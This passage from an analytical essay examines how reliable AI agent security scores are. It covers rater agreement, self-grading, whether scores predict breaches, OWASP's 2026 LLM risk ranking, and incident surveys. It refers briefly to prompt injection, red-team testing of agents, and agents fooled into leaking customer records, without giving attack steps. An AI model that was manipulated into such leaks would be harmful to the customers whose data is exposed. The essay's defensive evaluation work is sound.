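Here kappa is 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Agent security readiness rubric* sets a target kappa of at least 0.6 for a trial on 12 systems, but lists the trial as pending and treats its scores as guidance until the trial is done. A trial this small would provide little evidence of how well assessors agree. In the example above, kappa would rise from 0.4 to 0.63 if one assessor changed a single verdict.

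The guide sensibly asks for two raters from different jobs, such as a security engineer and an AI engineer, and for specific evidence behind each score, even when a control is missing. The raters must settle disagreements of two or more points before they record a verdict. However, the difference between a 1 and a 2 can decide whether an agent may run, so they should settle that disagreement too. For now, the guide advises raters to discuss disagreements instead of averaging their scores.

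*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on a related task. Two people independently sorted 100 security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, into OWASP's risk categories for LLM applications. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76. Two assessors of a live agent would probably agree less often, because they may interview different employees or try different attacks, whereas these two read the same advisories and followed a detailed guideline.

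Testers will probably also agree more on some controls than on others. Two testers who use one customer's token to request another customer's order will see the same refusal, but they could easily disagree about whether an attack team was skilled enough for its tests to count as adaptive.

### Whether companies grade themselves accurately

Companies often grade themselves on maturity scales, and Saleme complained that OWASP's matrix can put such a company in the same cell as one that outsiders have tested. Survey answers give some reason to doubt self-assessments. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), most enterprises reported strong visibility into their agents. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026) a day later, apparently about the same survey, reported that 82% of organisations had agents they didn't know about. If both figures come from the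 same respondents, more than 30% of them claimed strong visibility and also had unknown agents.

This does not compare maturity levels with audits, although that comparison would be simple to run. A company would grade each control, and an auditor who hadn't seen the grades would then assess the same controls. The company's grades could be too high or too low, because a supplier that shows its grades to customers benefits from rounding up, while a security team that wants a larger budget benefits from rounding down. Auditors therefore couldn't use the error they measured in one group to correct the other group's grades.

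### Whether higher scores go with fewer incidents

Even accurate grades might not predict breaches. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford acknowledged to Help Net Security in March 2026 that no large study had yet followed companies over time to compare incident rates under technically specific frameworks with those under broader governance.

Comparing scores with reported incidents could even make a company with fewer breaches look as if it had more. Suppose one company's agents leak records 20 times in a year and it notices 10% of the leaks. Another company, with much better monitoring, has five leaks and notices 80%. The first reports two incidents and the second reports four, although the second had a quarter as many leaks.

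Timing can bias the results in the same direction. If a survey covers current controls and last year's incidents, a company that replaced its shared key after a breach will report both a good control and a breach. Companies that attract more attacks also have more reason to invest in security.

A better study would grade the agents first and count leaks afterwards. Researchers could plant the same kinds of dummy records at every company, so that the count depends less on each company's monitoring. They could also allow for differences such as how many emails each agent receives. If 10% of poorly graded agents and 5% of well-graded ones leaked data within a year, the study would need about 430 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers caught only half the agents that leaked, they would need about 900 in each group.

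Researchers could get a faster answer by having outsiders attack agents that assessors have already graded. The outsiders would have to use new attacks, because a control reaches Level 4 partly by withstanding attacks, and reusing those would make the grades predict the results by definition. Even with new attacks, the study would show whether scores predict how often attacks succeed in tests, not how often real attackers try.

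Cyber insurers could help by comparing applicants' answers about their controls with later claims. But claims also miss some incidents. The shop might never file one for a leaked address if the leak cost it nothing, even if the customer was seriously harmed.

Some experience from conventional security may carry over to agents. Koyejo compares agent controls with multi-factor login, and argues that specific, auditable controls reduced breach risk in ways that broad policy commitments could not. Nancy Wang of 1Password says that least privilege and short-lived credentials made it harder for attackers to move between systems. Neither gives figures in the interview, and both work with companies that sell security products.

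Their argument supports particular controls more than overall scores. A database refuses an expired token whether a person or an agent presents it, so what companies have learned about credentials should largely apply to agents. Evidence about passwords is much less relevant to injection defences, because a model's resistance can change with the wording of an email. And even if multi-factor login prevents many breaches, that doesn't show that a company at Level 4 has fewer breaches than one at Level 3.

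### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 ranks risks, not companies, but its makers also had to decide how far to trust incident records. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) and ReversingLabs, a software security company, describe the new method:

1. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most.
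2. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.
3. Automated classifiers read the records and identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort.
4. The vote received 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%.

The project's leaders kept the second weight low because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the practitioners' judgement. They thought it was large enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the records differed sharply. Misinformation moved up from ninth to seventh because voters had ranked it near the bottom but it ranked near the top in the records.

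Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. It stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. The published weights don't fully explain this. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the vote and the incident data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If both put it second, its weighted average rank would be 2. Prompt injection, with first place in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, would have an average of

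$$0.75\times 1+0.25\times 11=3.5$$

and would fall behind. The project must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted the incident counts.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. Let $A$ be the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $d$ the share of successes that someone recognises as prompt injection, and $q$ the share of those that become public. The number of public records is then

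$$N_{\text{public}}=A\,s\,d\,q$$

Good defences lower $s$, but poor logs lower $d$ and company secrecy lowers $q$. Two public records could mean that there were four successful attacks and half became public, or that there were 100 and 2% did. Invicti, which sells application security tools, therefore goes too far when it concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. Researchers could learn more by putting undefended dummy agents online and counting the attempts and successes themselves.

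The result also depends on who labels the records. Shifat and colleagues studied 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The standard labels describe the coding flaw, such as code injection, but don't record whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to review 133 software packages by hand to find which were connected with LLMs.

Shifat and colleagues sorted 100 advisories and found that prompt injection was the third most common risk, at 18%, behind supply chain risks at 44% and excessive agency at 20%. OWASP's raw count put prompt injection outside the top ten. Both counts may be accurate, because they drew on different sources and Shifat and colleagues could assign an advisory to several categories. But a company that used the 100 advisories to weight its controls would give injection defences far more weight than one that used OWASP's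 count.

Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in software that many people use. If the shop's agent leaked an address because of the shop's own database key, the leak would probably never appear there, since nobody else runs that agent.

### What the surveys count

Some entries in incident databases aren't incidents. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), which describes a survey by SailPoint, a seller of identity security software. In the survey, 80% of companies using agents said the agents had behaved unexpectedly. TechRadar's *Love and hate* gives the number of respondents as 353. Anyone counting the monitor's entries would count all those companies' problems as one incident.

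The AIUC-1 Consortium's briefing also says that 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents. Its examples, unauthorised system access and improper data exposure, closely match those CFO Dive quotes from SailPoint's report. The briefing may therefore be repeating SailPoint's result rather than independently confirming it. The consortium also promotes its own certification standard, so it has an interest in a high figure.

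The briefing also cites an EY survey in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. A failure could be a mistake that involved no attacker. By contrast, one in five organisations reported a breach linked to AI that staff used without approval. Neither figure measures how often agents like the shop's are breached.

Even surveys from one publisher can differ widely. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release says that 65% of respondents had an agent-related incident in the past year. Its *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), published six days earlier, puts the share at nearly half. Security companies commissioned both April reports. Token Security commissioned the one on visibility, and Zenity commissioned the earlier one. The gap could come from different respondents or different definitions of an incident, and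 it is large enough to hide any moderate benefit from better controls.

Questions about what companies do are somewhat more useful, because respondents can check the answers. In SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*, 19% of respondents said they tested their systems with attacks, and 25% said they had no controls specific to AI. If those answers are accurate, fewer than one in five companies surveyed could have any control at Level 4.

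### Using scores that nobody has validated

The shop can act on its score of 1 for credentials without a study of 860 agents. It can replace the key, revoke the old one and check that the old key no longer opens the database. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." This reasoning doesn't depend on incident statistics, because anyone can test what a token opens.

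Scoring can also reveal controls that nobody has thought about. A company that has just bought a filter may want to discuss only prompt injection, but an assessor who has to fill in five grades must also ask who can read the database key. The grades then help the company decide what to fix first.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize doubts that inspection can make an agent secure. He told ReversingLabs that an agent produces new behaviour every time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would focus on detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and adapting the system. This is a good objection to grades based on a model's past behaviour, but a much weaker one to grades based on a database rule, which applies whatever the model requests.

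A more practical danger is that people start working to raise the score. A manager whose bonus depends on the average may prefer improving output checks and monitoring to replacing a key that every tool relies on.

How much validation a score needs depends on what people use it for. If the shop uses its grades to choose the next repair, a mistake may waste a few weeks of work. An insurer who sets a premium by the score, or a customer who chooses a supplier by it, is using the score as a forecast and needs evidence that agents with higher scores leak less.
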